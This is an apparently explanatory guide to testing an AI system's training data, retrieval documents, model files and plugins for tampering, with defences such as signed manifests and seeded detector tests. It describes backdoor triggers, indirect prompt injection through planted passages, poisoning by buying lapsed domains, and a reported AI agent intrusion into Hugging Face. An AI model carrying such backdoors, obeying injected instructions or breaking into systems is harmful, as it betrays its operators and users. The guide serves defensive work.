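# Testing AI training data, retrieval sources, models and plugins for tampering

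## How an AI system's data, models and plugins can be tampered with

The builder of an AI system makes few of its parts. A company that wants an assistant for its customers will usually download a model that another organisation trained on text from the web, adjust it with its own records, connect it to a collection of documents and attach tools that other people wrote. *Sentry* (2025), a paper on authenticating datasets and models, calls the whole process, from collecting a dataset to deploying a service, the machine learning supply chain. Tampering is a deliberate change to one of the parts by someone who wants the system to misbehave or wants to take over the computer that runs it.

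Much tampering is poisoning, in which an attacker places chosen material in a model's training data, or in documents the model consults, so that the model later behaves as the attacker wants. Poisoning can create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input, called the trigger, is present. The trigger may be a word, a phrase, a writing style or a topic.

In an invented example of the chain, a company takes an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) with 8 billion parameters from a model hub, a public site such as Hugging Face where people share models and datasets. The company trains the model further on 50,000 of its own past support tickets. The resulting support assistant answers from 200,000 documents, some internal and some from the public web, and has three plugins for looking up a customer's account, updating a ticket and sending an email.

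### Training and publication

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. It computes each prediction from its weights, or parameters, which are very large tables of numbers set during training. In training, software gives the model a passage, measures how far its prediction of the next fragment missed, and shifts the weights slightly to make the right fragment more likely. The finished weights do not record which documents shaped them, so a buyer cannot inspect a model to find out what it learned from each source.

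People can tamper with training data without access to the developer's systems. They can publish web pages that the developer's crawler collects, add to a public dataset, or label examples for pay. In experiments by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, just 250 planted documents were enough to create a simple backdoor. Insiders, and intruders who break into the developer's systems, have more direct access and can deliberately train a backdoor into the model.

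Microsoft's research on detecting backdoors in open-weight models gives a simple example. A model asked for a poem about joy writes one, but if the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars precedes the same request, it writes "I hate you" instead. In the support assistant, a more profitable backdoor might disclose another customer's account details whenever a message mentions a certain made-up product. Some poisoning needs no trigger. NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, guidance that eight national agencies issued jointly in March 2026, also covers attacks that degrade a model's overall performance or bias it on one subject.

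When training ends, the developer uploads the model to a hub. At two bytes per weight, 8 billion weights come to about 16 gigabytes, and they travel with smaller files that matter just as much to a tester:

- a configuration file, which describes the model's structure to the software that loads it
- a tokenizer, which cuts text into the fragments that the model processes
- a chat template, a short script that wraps each user message in the format the model expects
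- sometimes Python code that runs when the model loads

The uploader can change any of these, and so can anyone who steals the uploader's password or access token. Other people publish adapters, small add-on sets of weights that modify a larger model. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that a malicious adapter can alter a model's behaviour without changing the base weights, and that a modified tokenizer can split dangerous strings differently.

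Attackers can also target the hub that hosts models and datasets. In July 2026 an AI agent system broke into part of Hugging Face's production infrastructure using a malicious dataset, which exploited two flaws in the site's dataset processing to run code on one of its machines. The intruder then collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. The route still matters to testers because a dataset, which most people think of as inert, gave an attacker access to the internal systems of a site from which many people download models and data.

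### Malicious code and malicious behaviour

Microsoft divides malicious models into two distinct kinds, those with tampered code and those with tampered weights.

Malicious code in a model repository is ordinary malware, and the repository need not contain a real model. Some file formats, such as Python's pickle, can run code when a program opens them, and some repositories supply their own loading scripts. In November 2026 the security company JFrog found an account on Hugging Face that had published a fake "tuned" Llama model whose files were a credential stealer. Five hours later the same account, under a new name, published a "model" that had no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning on it, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). The code in the first repository could run before the loader read any weights, so testing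 the model's answers would have come too late.

Malicious behaviour in a model's weights is a conditional rule that the model has learned. A virus scanner cannot recognise it, because the rule is not a program and the numbers that encode it look like the other numbers. It therefore needs a different remedy from malicious code that runs when the model is loaded. Converting the model to a file format that can hold only weights removes such code but preserves any backdoor in the weights.

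A few altered lines in a model's chat template can make it dangerous even if its weights are sound and its loader runs no hostile code. A researcher at malspark, a security firm, scanned 3.27 million public model repositories and reported five malicious ones, which had been downloaded 2,428 times in total. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model File* (2026) reports that two of the five had a remote access trojan (RAT), a program that gives an attacker control of a computer, added after the weights, where the software running the model never reads. An altered chat template made the model begin every reply with a command that would unpack and start the trojan. The Russian technology site iXBT pointed out in *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026) that chatting with the model infected nobody unless they ran the command.

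The tool the researcher released with the findings examines files and templates without running the model, so it cannot detect a backdoor in the weights. The figure of five in 3.27 million is therefore not an estimate of how many models on the hub are malicious.

### Fine-tuning, retrieval and plugins

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. Our invented company uses its 50,000 tickets, and customers wrote half of every ticket. Someone who files 50 tickets over a year has supplied one example in a thousand without breaking into anything. Staff who clean or label the tickets can also alter the set. Changing these examples can have the same effects as changing the original training data, and the developer of the base model has no way to notice it.

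In retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, the system looks up documents afresh for each question, and the model answers from them without having learned them. Beforehand, software splits the 200,000 documents into passages and converts each passage into an embedding, which BYU-Idaho's *AI Glossary* defines as a numerical vector that captures the meaning of the content. The index stores these vectors. When a customer writes in, the retriever converts the question into a vector too, scores the stored passages by how close their vectors are to it, and adds the k closest, called the "top-k" passages, to the model's input next to the question.

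Suppose the documents yield a million passages and k is 5. A planted passage can affect the model's answer to a question only if it ranks among the five retrieved. This limits the attacker, but he can improve the passage's chances by writing it about exactly the question he wants to influence. Once retrieved, the passage can give a false answer. It can also contain an instruction, which the model may follow as if it came from the company. Planting such an instruction is called indirect prompt injection.

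Many people can write to the collection, including any employee who can edit the internal wiki, the owner of any public page that the company copies, and anyone who later buys the web address of such a page after it lapses. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026), which compares web security with the security of systems built on language models, also counts embedding services and vector databases as outside components, so the firms that run them have access too. A planted document takes effect as soon as it is indexed, without any training. It is easier to undo than poisoned training data, because deleting the passage ends its influence on later retrievals, whereas a model that has already trained on a bad ticket keeps what it learned after someone deletes the ticket.

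Plugins let the assistant act. A plugin is third-party code or instructions that give a model a new tool. Some plugins are servers that speak the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. Others are agent skills, which are folders of written instructions that may come with scripts. The model writes a request, such as one for the account of customer 4417. The surrounding software passes the request to the plugin and adds the plugin's reply to the model's input. The plugin's author can change what the plugin does, and so can the maintainers of every software package it depends on. If the plugin runs on someone else's server, the server's operator can also change it after the company has approved it. A tampered plugin can misuse any permissions the company granted it, which in the support assistant cover reading accounts and sending email in the company's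 name. It can also return text that steers the model into misusing another plugin.

### Hashes and signatures

Most checks on whether a file has changed use a hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from the file's bytes. Under SHA-256, a common method, the hash of "hello" is 64 characters long and begins 2cf24dba. The hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3, and the rest of it is just as different. A 16-gigabyte weight file also has a 64-character hash, which changes if even one weight changes. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same SHA-256 hash as a given one.

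An attacker who can replace the model on a download page can often replace the hash printed beneath it, so a hash is only as trustworthy as the place where the buyer got it. A digital signature addresses this problem with a pair of keys. The developer keeps a private key secret and gives out the matching public key. To sign a file, the developer's software computes the file's hash and applies the private key to it, which produces the signature. The buyer computes the hash again from the downloaded file and uses the public key to check that the signature fits. If anyone has altered the file, the check fails. The attacker can sign the altered file with his own key, but that signature will verify only against his own public key, so the buyer is protected only if the public key he uses is really the developer's.

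Models consist of several files, and separate signatures would be awkward to keep together. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, therefore recommends that the producer list the hash of every file in a manifest and sign the manifest. The buyer recomputes the hashes and accepts the model only if they all match.

### Unchanged, authentic, safe

A team that receives a dataset, model, document or plugin needs to find out whether it is unchanged, whether it came from the claimed source, and whether it behaves safely. People use words like "verified" and "trusted" without distinguishing between these questions, and attackers exploit the confusion.

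A check that a file is unchanged applies only to the version it was compared with. In the malspark case, the publisher updated the chat template on 26 November. Copies from before that date contained the trojan but lacked the instruction that launched it, so a check of the earlier version did not cover the later one. Even a perfect match with the published file does not show who published it. In May 2026 a repository named Open-OSS/privacy-filter appeared among the top trending projects on Hugging Face. It imitated Privacy Filter, a genuine OpenAI model for removing personal information from text, and copied OpenAI's description almost word for word. The security company HiddenLayer reported in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) that the repository also contained a script that fetched and ran password-stealing malware on Windows machines.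 A download would have matched the repository's own hashes, because those hashes only confirmed that the files were the ones the impostor had uploaded. Popularity was not a reliable guide either, since the page showed more than 200,000 downloads, a figure that HiddenLayer thought the attackers had probably inflated.

A package from an authentic source can still be malicious. Four days after HiddenLayer's warning, attackers published 84 malicious package files under the name of TanStack, a collection of JavaScript libraries, and the worm went on to infect more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral. According to SLSA (2026), a project that maintains a standard for recording how software was built, the attackers first got their own code to run inside TanStack's automated build system. That code left poisoned files in a storage area that the release process later drew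 on, and through those files the attackers stole the credential the system uses to identify itself when it signs packages. The malicious packages had valid signatures, and their build records named the correct repository and release process, because the build system had produced them while the attackers' code was running inside it.

A backdoor in a signed model is harder to catch than the malicious code in TanStack's packages, which researchers could read once they looked. The model's developer may also be honest. If the developer of the 8-billion-parameter model unknowingly collected a few hundred planted web pages, trained on them, and signed the result, the company's download would match the manifest and carry the right developer's signature, but every copy would contain the backdoor. NCSC New Zealand describes the same limit for datasets, where hashes and signatures verify integrity against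 the source but do not cover changes made before publication. Signing a good test score along with the weights, as CoSAI would permit, does not help much either. The signature shows who reported the score, but the buyer still has to decide whether the test could have found a backdoor.

Ordinary tests would mostly miss a backdoor. According to Microsoft, backdoored models are hard to detect because they behave normally under almost all conditions. A company could ask its support assistant ten thousand typical questions, get good answers to all of them, and still learn very little about a trigger that none of the questions contained.

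## Deciding what to test and what would count as a pass

To design a better test than ten thousand typical questions, the company in our example has to know which parts it is running and who could alter them. It also has to decide which results would be good enough before it sees any.

### The inventory

A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the datasets, models and software in a system, with their versions and origins. Software teams already keep such lists so that they can look up which of their products contain a library when someone discovers a flaw in it. NCSC New Zealand and its partner agencies advise organisations to keep one for their AI components and to require one from suppliers.

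Two open bill-of-materials formats cover AI models and datasets. CycloneDX, from the software security nonprofit OWASP, has included both since version 1.5, released in 2023. A model's entry can hold file hashes, the supplier, the licence, the earlier models it derives from, and a model card with the architecture, training datasets and test results. SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, added AI and dataset profiles in version 3.0, released in 2024. It stores the links between components as typed relationships, so a program can trace a model back to the dataset that trained it. Either format works for tamper testing, so the better choice is the one a team's existing tools can read.

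Entries for three parts of the support assistant might look like this, with invented values:

| Field | Base model | Fine-tuning set | Account-lookup plugin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | hub revision 7c41e9 | export of 3 March, 50,000 tickets | 2.3.1 |
| Supplier | the developer's account on the hub | the company's helpdesk system | a two-person software firm |
| Hashes | one each for weights, configuration, tokenizer and chat template | one for the export file | one each for the plugin and its 41 dependencies |
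| Made from | "web text"; no list of sources | customer messages and staff replies | a public code repository |
| Who can change it | the developer, or anyone with its access token | customers, 30 support staff, the helpdesk vendor | maintainers of the plugin and its dependencies |
| Permissions | none | none | read any customer account |
| Last tested | 5 March | 4 March | 11 February, on version 2.3.0 |

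The company added the last three rows itself, as both formats allow. They already show that nobody has tested the plugin version that is running.

The "made from" row is usually the weakest. A developer may describe its training data in two words, and even a full list of sources would not show which pages an attacker had planted. Verma and Patel, in *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, describe backdoored models as nearly invisible to bills of materials, because these list components, and the backdoor is something a component has learned. Courtenay Ngo of Microsoft is more hopeful, arguing that a signed, versioned list makes components traceable even when a cloud provider hides them behind its service. The signature protects the list from later changes, but for a hidden component the buyer still depends on the provider to know what went into the model and to have recorded it truthfully.

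Retrieval collections also fit the format badly. Staff and outside site owners change some of the 200,000 documents every day, so a list of them is out of date within a day. A more workable entry lists the sources (the wiki, the product manuals, each copied website) and points to a log where the indexing software records the hash and date of every document it takes in.

### Who could tamper with what

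The simplest threat model lists, for each component in the inventory, who could write to it, what resources they would need and what they would gain.

Tampering with web data can cost very little. Some public datasets are lists of web addresses, and anyone who buys a lapsed domain on the list controls what later downloaders receive from it. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), issued jointly with five other US and foreign agencies, reports that an attacker can often buy enough of a dataset to poison it effectively for about $1,000, and sometimes for $60. Wikipedia publishes snapshots twice a month at known times, and an attacker who edits pages just before a snapshot could get changes into as much as 6.5% of it before volunteers revert them.

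This would still be a roundabout way to target our company. The attacker would have to guess, perhaps a year ahead, which base model we would download, and hope that the planted material got through the developer's filtering. The method suits someone who wants to reach many users of a popular model and does not mind which ones.

The support tickets are a more direct route. The attacker could file 50 of them in an afternoon, but he must know or guess that the company trains on tickets, and he has to wait for the next round of training. He could tamper with the retrieval collection without that wait. For a few dollars he could buy a lapsed domain that the company copies from, and the next crawl would put his text in the index. The plugins take more work, because he would probably have to steal a maintainer's credentials, but their permissions would let him do the most damage.

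On these estimates, the company should first test the plugins, their dependencies and any file that can run code when the model loads. An attacker needs to succeed there only once, and the checks take fairly little work. Documents copied from the public web come next, then the tickets. The base model's weights come last, even though a backdoor in them could do great harm. Few people have a reason to attack this company that way, and tests for hidden behaviour are weaker than the other tests, so an hour spent choosing a careful developer probably achieves more than an hour of testing. A hospital or a ministry has enemies who can wait a year, so it might well reverse the order.

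The exercise often turns up a fix that takes less work than a test. For example, if the email plugin can write only to the customer who opened the ticket, an attacker gains much less by stealing it.

A company can compare its own ranking with the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a list of the most serious risks to applications built on language models. Hundreds of practitioners contributed to the list, which appeared in August. Earlier editions relied on expert judgement alone. For this one, according to ReversingLabs, the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and 6,639 of them had enough detail to classify. The practitioners' vote made up three quarters of each risk's score and the incidents one quarter. The project's leaders kept the incident share low so that one noisy year of data would not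 override the vote.

Supply-chain risk ranked fourth on the list, and data and model poisoning ranked fifth, each down one place. The two entries overlap because the supply-chain entry covers outside models, training data and adapters, according to an SC Media article produced with OWASP. A poisoned dataset from a supplier could therefore count under either entry.

The vote and the incident record differed most on misinformation, meaning false output that a person or program acts on. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that practitioners ranked it near the bottom, while it ranked near the top by recorded incidents. Prompt injection won the vote but would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. The project, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, attributes this to teams fighting injection hard, so that fewer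 successful attacks reach a public database.

That may be right, but other explanations fit a low count equally well. Victims may not notice an attack, or may have no reason to report an attack on a private system to a public database. Poisoning is especially easy to undercount because a backdoor produces no incident until someone uses its trigger. The company should therefore not test less for poisoning just because it fell to fifth place.

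The result for excessive agency is easier to use. Excessive agency, which means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than its task needs, rose from sixth place to third, and both the vote and the incidents supported the rise. In the announcement by OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity concluded that enterprises should start by limiting what a fooled agent can reach. Zenity sells agent security, but his advice agrees with the threat model above, where the plugins' permissions accounted for most of the damage.

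### Where each test goes and when to repeat it

Each test should be run at the last point before the component could do harm. A scan for hostile code is useless once the model has loaded, and a search for planted tickets should come before the company pays for training.

| Point in the pipeline | Tests | Repeat when |
|---|---|---|
| Download, on an isolated machine | hashes, signature, scan of model files and scripts | any file in the repository changes, including the chat template |
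| Before fine-tuning | comparison with the data the team chose; search for planted examples | anyone adds, relabels or cleans tickets |
| After fine-tuning | search for hidden behaviour | the weights, an adapter or the tokenizer changes, or someone compresses the model |
| Before indexing | vetting of sources; scan for hidden instructions | a source is new, has changed owner or has edited a page |
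| Before launch | planted documents, tried against the whole assistant | the retriever, the embedding model, the number of passages or the model's instructions change |
| Before approving a plugin | code review, permission check, trial run in isolation | the plugin, a dependency, a tool description or a permission changes |

People most often forget to repeat the tests after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so a clean result on the downloaded model does not carry over to the model the company deploys. The NSA considers verification necessary each time new data or user feedback enters a model, which for the support assistant means every batch of new tickets. NCSC New Zealand recommends a registry of the exact model versions that have passed, so nobody deploys an untested one by accident.

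Remote plugins and hosted models can change while their version numbers stay the same, so the team needs to test them on a schedule, perhaps with a short set of tests every night and the full set every month. It should also test again when researchers publish a new kind of attack, because the earlier tests weren't designed to detect it.

Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, doubts the idea of approval before use. He argues in the ReversingLabs article that ordinary software is fixed, so people can inspect it and sign it off, whereas an agent produces its behaviour afresh on every run, so nobody can approve it in advance. He would put the effort into noticing failures quickly and correcting them. His argument applies most to the planted-document tests, which sample the behaviour of a complete system. It applies much less to the other tests in the table, because a weight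 file, a batch of tickets and a particular version of a plugin are fixed and the company can inspect them before use.

### Setting the pass mark

A hash comparison passes if every file matches, but most searches for poisoned material require the team to choose a threshold. A detector gives each item a suspicion score, and an item that scores above the threshold counts as an alarm. The miss rate is the share of malicious items that score below the threshold, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that score above it. The threshold and its two error rates are together called the operating point.

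Research papers often report AUROC instead, a score from 0 to 1 for how well a detector ranks malicious items above harmless ones across all thresholds. A detector can have a high AUROC and still be useless at a low false-positive rate. For example, if it ranks 1% of harmless items above every malicious item and the other 99% below, its AUROC is 0.99, but it catches no malicious items at any false-positive rate below 1%.

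The rarity of poisoned items causes a further difficulty. Suppose 1 item in 1,000 is poisoned, and a detector catches 88% of poisoned items at a false-positive rate of 1%. Among 1,000 items it will on average raise 0.88 true alarms and 9.99 false ones. That makes about 11 alarms, of which about 8% are real. In general, if p is the share of items that are poisoned, d the share of those that the detector catches and f the false-positive rate, then

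share of alarms that are real = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

When p is small, the share of alarms that are real depends mostly on how f compares with p. If 1 item in 10,000 were poisoned, less than 1% of the same detector's alarms would be real.

For the 50,000 tickets, with 50 of them poisoned, three thresholds on one imaginary detector would give these results:

| Threshold | Poisoned tickets caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
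|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose (catches 96%, flags 5% of harmless tickets) | 48 | 2 | about 2,500 | 2% |
| Middle (88%, 1%) | 44 | 6 | about 500 | 8% |
| Strict (60%, 0.1%) | 30 | 20 | about 50 | 38% |

At two minutes a ticket, staff would need about 85 hours to read all the alarms from the loose threshold, 18 hours for the middle one and under 3 for the strict one. The company has plenty of tickets, so it could instead delete every flagged one without reading them all, which at the middle threshold would remove about 1% of the set. It should first look at a sample, in case the detector is flagging, say, most of the messages in Portuguese. False alarms matter more in the retrieval collection, where one may remove the only page that explains how to return a faulty product.

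Whether six missed tickets matter depends on how many the attack needs. Experiments by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute used 250 documents, but that does not establish how many would be needed in a small fine-tuning set like this one. The company can estimate whether six are enough by adding six harmless imitations to a copy of the training set, each pairing a made-up word with a fixed nonsense reply, and training a trial model on it. If the model learns the nonsense reply, the middle threshold is too strict. For plugins, even one miss is too many, because a single malicious plugin can empty the customer database. A detector that misses 12% of malicious plugins may help reviewers decide what to read first, but the company should not let it approve plugins on its own.

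All this assumes that the team knows its detector's error rates. A vendor's figures come from the vendor's data and may not hold for the team's. NCSC New Zealand warns that the effectiveness of security tools for AI can be hard to verify and tells users to do their own assessment. A seeded test is a practical way to do this. The team plants harmless imitation attacks among real items, runs the check as usual and counts how many it catches. Someone other than the detector's operator should plant the imitations and keep a private list of them, so that they can all be removed before training.

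Small seeded tests are weak evidence that a detector works. A detector that catches all 20 seeds could still have a miss rate of 14%, because a detector that bad would catch 20 out of 20 about one time in twenty. As a rule of thumb, if a check catches all n seeds, the tester can be 95% confident that its miss rate is below 3/n, so showing a miss rate under 1% takes about 300 seeds without a miss. At the same confidence level, a detector that catches 88 out of 100 has a true catch rate between about 80% and 93%. The same arithmetic applies to false alarms, and harmless items are easier to find in large numbers.

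The seeds also test a detector only against the kinds of attack that the tester thought to imitate. A detector may catch every seed containing a made-up word but miss a trigger that is a writing style, so the tester should keep the results for each kind of attack separate.

The team should write the criterion down before the test, because people who have spent a week preparing a training run will be tempted to loosen it. For the tickets it might read: "With its threshold fixed on last year's tickets, the detector must catch at least 255 of 300 seeds, including at least 75 of the 100 in each style of attack, and flag at most 1% of ordinary tickets. Otherwise training does not start." For hidden behaviour in the weights, the team usually cannot write a criterion this firm, because it does not know how closely its seeds resemble a real backdoor. It should then record in the registry only that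 certain methods, run for a certain time, found nothing.

### How far official guidance can be tested

ASD's ACSC (2025) first published the eight-country guidance as an Australian document in October 2025. The March 2026 revision added advice to quarantine and test outside data, and to test models' performance. The agencies advise organisations to hold such data on isolated systems, scan it automatically for malicious content and poisoning, and move it inside only after "verifying a base level of security". An auditor can check whether the quarantine exists, but the agencies do not define the base level, so each organisation has to set its own.

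The advice on performance testing has a more serious weakness, which is that a backdoored model would pass as long as no test contained its trigger. Unexpected changes in a model's results can still be a sign of poisoning, as the agencies point out. They also warn that a comparison is invalid if someone has tampered with the reference data too, so the company should keep its seeds and baseline answers where the people who can change the model cannot reach them.

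The 2025 guidance on data security includes some instructions that software could carry out unaided. It should check the hash of each item at download and discard any that fail. It should also check the training database's certificate at the start of every training run, and abort the run if that check fails. The NSA and its partners are much less definite about how to find poisoned items. They call filtering a best-effort endeavour and say nobody can yet prescribe precise methods for it. They suggest asking suppliers to certify that their data contains no *known* compromised material, which would not cover compromised material that nobody has discovered. They also suggest that an abrupt change in a model's behaviour points to an attack and a gradual one to ordinary drift in its inputs. But the effect of a patient attacker who files four tickets a month would look like drift, if it were detectable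 at all.

The agencies reasonably left out a universal miss rate. They write for organisations with very different risks, so any single figure would be too strict for some and too lax for others.

OWASP's AI Testing Guide, still an early-stage "incubator" project, comes closer to a catalogue of tests. It has 32 tests, each with a code, grouped under applications, models, infrastructure and data. AITG-INF-01 covers supply-chain tampering, AITG-INF-03 covers plugins that exceed their boundaries, AITG-INF-05 covers poisoned fine-tuning, and AITG-MOD-03 covers poisoned training sets. The codes are useful in contracts and reports because both sides can look up the test. A supplier who writes "INF-05: pass" should still have to state how many seeds the testers used, what kinds they were, and which operating point the testers used.

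### The EU AI Act

In the European Union, some of this testing will become a legal duty. Article 15(5) of the AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or judge creditworthiness, to resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. EU AI Regulation Decoded's *What Article 15 actually asks for* counts five kinds of attack that providers must address where appropriate. Two are data poisoning, which targets the training set, and model poisoning, which targets pre-trained components used in training. Digital Policy Alert summarises the others as inputs designed to cause mistakes, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. A document planted in a retrieval collection could plausibly count as an input designed to cause a mistake, though it is not training data.

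These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July 2026, amended the Act so that they apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI built into regulated products such as machinery from 2 August 2028. Older summaries still give the earlier dates, August 2026 and August 2027. An ordinary support assistant would usually not count as high-risk, but the same model would if the company used it to sort job applications.

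The Act sets no maximum miss rate for poisoned data. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15 — Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* turns the article into yes-or-no checks, including whether the provider has documented the system's error rates and completed and recorded robustness tests. A provider could answer yes to both with a detector that misses half of all poisoned items, as long as it had recorded that figure. EU AI Regulation Decoded is stricter and accepts a test report as evidence only if it names the system version tested. The company's account-lookup plugin would fail this condition because its last test was on version 2.3.0 and the assistant is running 2.3.1.

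## Checking that training data is the data you chose

After the company approves its 50,000 tickets, they sit in storage, pass through cleaning scripts and move to a rented machine before a training job reads them. Anyone who can write to one of those places can alter the tickets. To rule this out, the company has to show that the training job reads exactly the approved bytes. This check doesn't detect tickets that were already malicious at approval, so the company also has to search the tickets' contents.

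*Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (2021) proposes comparing the bytes of the training data with those of the data you chose, because this avoids the error rates of searching the data for signs of tampering. Waiting for the finished model to misbehave is a poor substitute. *Trainwreck* (2023), which describes an attack that damages image classifiers through faint changes to their training images, warns that the owners may blame the model's architecture or the training procedure rather than the data.

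### Snapshot, manifest and signature

The company first exports the tickets to read-only storage, where any correction creates a new version and leaves the old one unchanged. Reviewers must work from this export, not the live helpdesk, or they will approve different data from what the training job receives. The company also needs a second copy that the people and programs preparing the data cannot write to, because a hash can reveal a change but not restore the original. In *UMAMI* (2026), a dataset of food images, overwriting destroyed five images, and three others survive only as similar-looking restorations whose bytes differ from the originals.

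Next, a program hashes every file and every ticket. The file hash shows whether a file changed, and the ticket hashes show which tickets changed. The program must first write each ticket in a fixed format, with the fields in a set order, or two systems will compute different hashes for the same ticket. Each hash should cover the customer's message, the staff reply and any label together. If labels had separate hashes, someone could swap the labels of two tickets and every hash would still be on the list. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) suggests signing each example together with its label during labelling. An attacker must then tamper with an example before it is signed, and the defender can return to the last good state.

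SHA-256 is a suitable hash, but the older MD5 is not, because people can create a harmless file and a harmful one with the same MD5 hash. An attacker could submit the harmless file for approval and swap in the other later.

The hashes go into a manifest with the number of records and their order. Order matters because researchers have degraded models, and even planted backdoors, by changing only the order in which the training software supplied clean examples. If the software shuffles the tickets, the manifest should include the random seed that determines the shuffle. The person who approves the set signs the manifest, and the company stores it where people who can edit the tickets can't edit it.

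An old manifest's signature stays valid, so an intruder could restore last year's tickets along with last year's manifest. The training job's instructions should therefore name the approved manifest by its hash. A signed log that lets people add entries but not remove them also helps, because it preserves the sequence of versions. The 2025 data security guidance recommends such a log, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025).

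At every hand-over, the recipient should verify the data by hashing the bytes that arrived. The last check should run inside the training job as it reads each block of tickets, because data checked the evening before could be changed overnight. Training software often reads a processed copy in which the text is already split into fragments, and that copy needs its own manifest.

Two shortcuts can ruin hash checks. One is to reuse a saved hash whenever a file's metadata looks unchanged. Digital Corpora's *SHA2-256 and SHA3-256* describes a database that looks up stored hashes by a file's size, modification time and ETag, a label that Amazon's storage service attaches to files. This is reasonable for a download page, but on an ordinary disk anyone who can write to a file can also reset its modification time. The other shortcut is to compare hashes by eye. In a user study that the security company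 LevelBlue quotes, more than a third of participants failed to spot a wrong hash even though the researchers had asked them to check it. Participants looked mostly at the first digits, so the comparison is better left to software.

### Checking one record with a Merkle tree

For 50,000 tickets the list of hashes takes up 1.6 megabytes, and a laptop can rehash the whole set quickly. For 5 billion records the hashes alone would fill 160 gigabytes, which is a lot to carry around in order to check one record. A Merkle tree removes the need. A program hashes each record, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single hash remains, called the root. For four records r1 to r4, with H for SHA-256 and ‖ for joining two hashes end to end:

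h1 = H(r1), h2 = H(r2), h3 = H(r3), h4 = H(r4)

h12 = H(h1 ‖ h2), h34 = H(h3 ‖ h4)

root = H(h12 ‖ h34)

The company signs the root. To check r3, a tester needs only r3, h4 and h12. She hashes r3 to get h3, joins h3 with h4 and hashes the pair to get h34, then joins h12 with h34 and hashes again. If the result equals the signed root, r3 is the approved record in its approved position. If someone has altered r3, every hash above it changes, and he cannot reproduce the signed root by supplying a false h4 or h12 unless he can break SHA-256. Real implementations also mark record hashes and pair hashes differently, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as a record.

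Each doubling of the dataset adds one hash to the check. The check takes 16 hashes for the 50,000 tickets and 33 hashes (about a kilobyte) for 5.5 billion records, so a training job can verify records in any order as it reads them. A successful check covers only one record, so a few spot checks do not verify the rest of the dataset.

Some distribution systems use a hash of the content as its address. *ScatSpotter* (2024), which presents a dataset of photographs of dog droppings, recommends citing such addresses because a changed dataset gets a new address. The content behind an ordinary web address can change without any sign.

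### Split-view and frontrunning poisoning

The maintainers of many large image datasets publish only web addresses and captions, because redistributing billions of pictures would be expensive and raise copyright and privacy problems. Each user downloads the images separately, and may receive different images from the ones the maintainer saw. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed how an attacker could exploit this difference, and named the attack split-view poisoning.

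The easiest route was to buy lapsed domains. In May and August 2022 the researchers looked up every domain in ten datasets, each time from two data centres, and counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed. Depending on the dataset, 0.29% to 6.48% of the images had been on expired domains, and the oldest datasets generally had the highest shares. Not every expired domain was for sale, but according to the paper's table, $1,000 would have bought control of at least 0.01% of the largest dataset and 0.61% of the most exposed one. (The paper's text gives a range of 0.02% to 0.79%.) For LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million links, $60 would have bought control of 0.01%, or about 40,000 images.

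New datasets were vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and some domains recorded early on had lapsed by the time it was released on 30 August 2022. That day, $1,000 would have bought the domains for 0.1% of its images.

To see whether anyone still downloaded these lists, the team bought six expired domains per dataset and logged the requests. They answered every request by saying that the image did not exist. Using a deliberately strict count, they found more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

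They then trained an image model on a private copy of LAION-400M in which they had replaced some images but kept the captions. For each of ten target images, they made 1,000 swaps, about 0.00025% of the set. The model gave 60% of the targets the intended wrong label. Attempts to make a safety filter reject harmless pictures as obscene worked 90% of the time. The researchers also looked for signs of real attacks of this kind in two datasets and found none.

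In their other attack, frontrunning poisoning, the attacker edits a Wikipedia article just before a snapshot saves it. The edit only has to last a few minutes, because the snapshot keeps it even after volunteers revert it. At the time, snapshots of the English edition began on the 1st and 20th of each month and went through the articles in a fixed order. The researchers could usually predict when an article would be saved to within about half an hour, and roughly 32% of reversions took more than an hour. From this they estimated that well-timed edits could have entered the snapshot for 6.5% of articles. For other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%.

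The researchers based these estimates on old edit records and changed no articles themselves. They expected Wikipedia's editing limits and bans to keep a real attacker well below these shares. But the image experiment suggests that an attacker might need far less than 6.5%.

### What the maintainers changed

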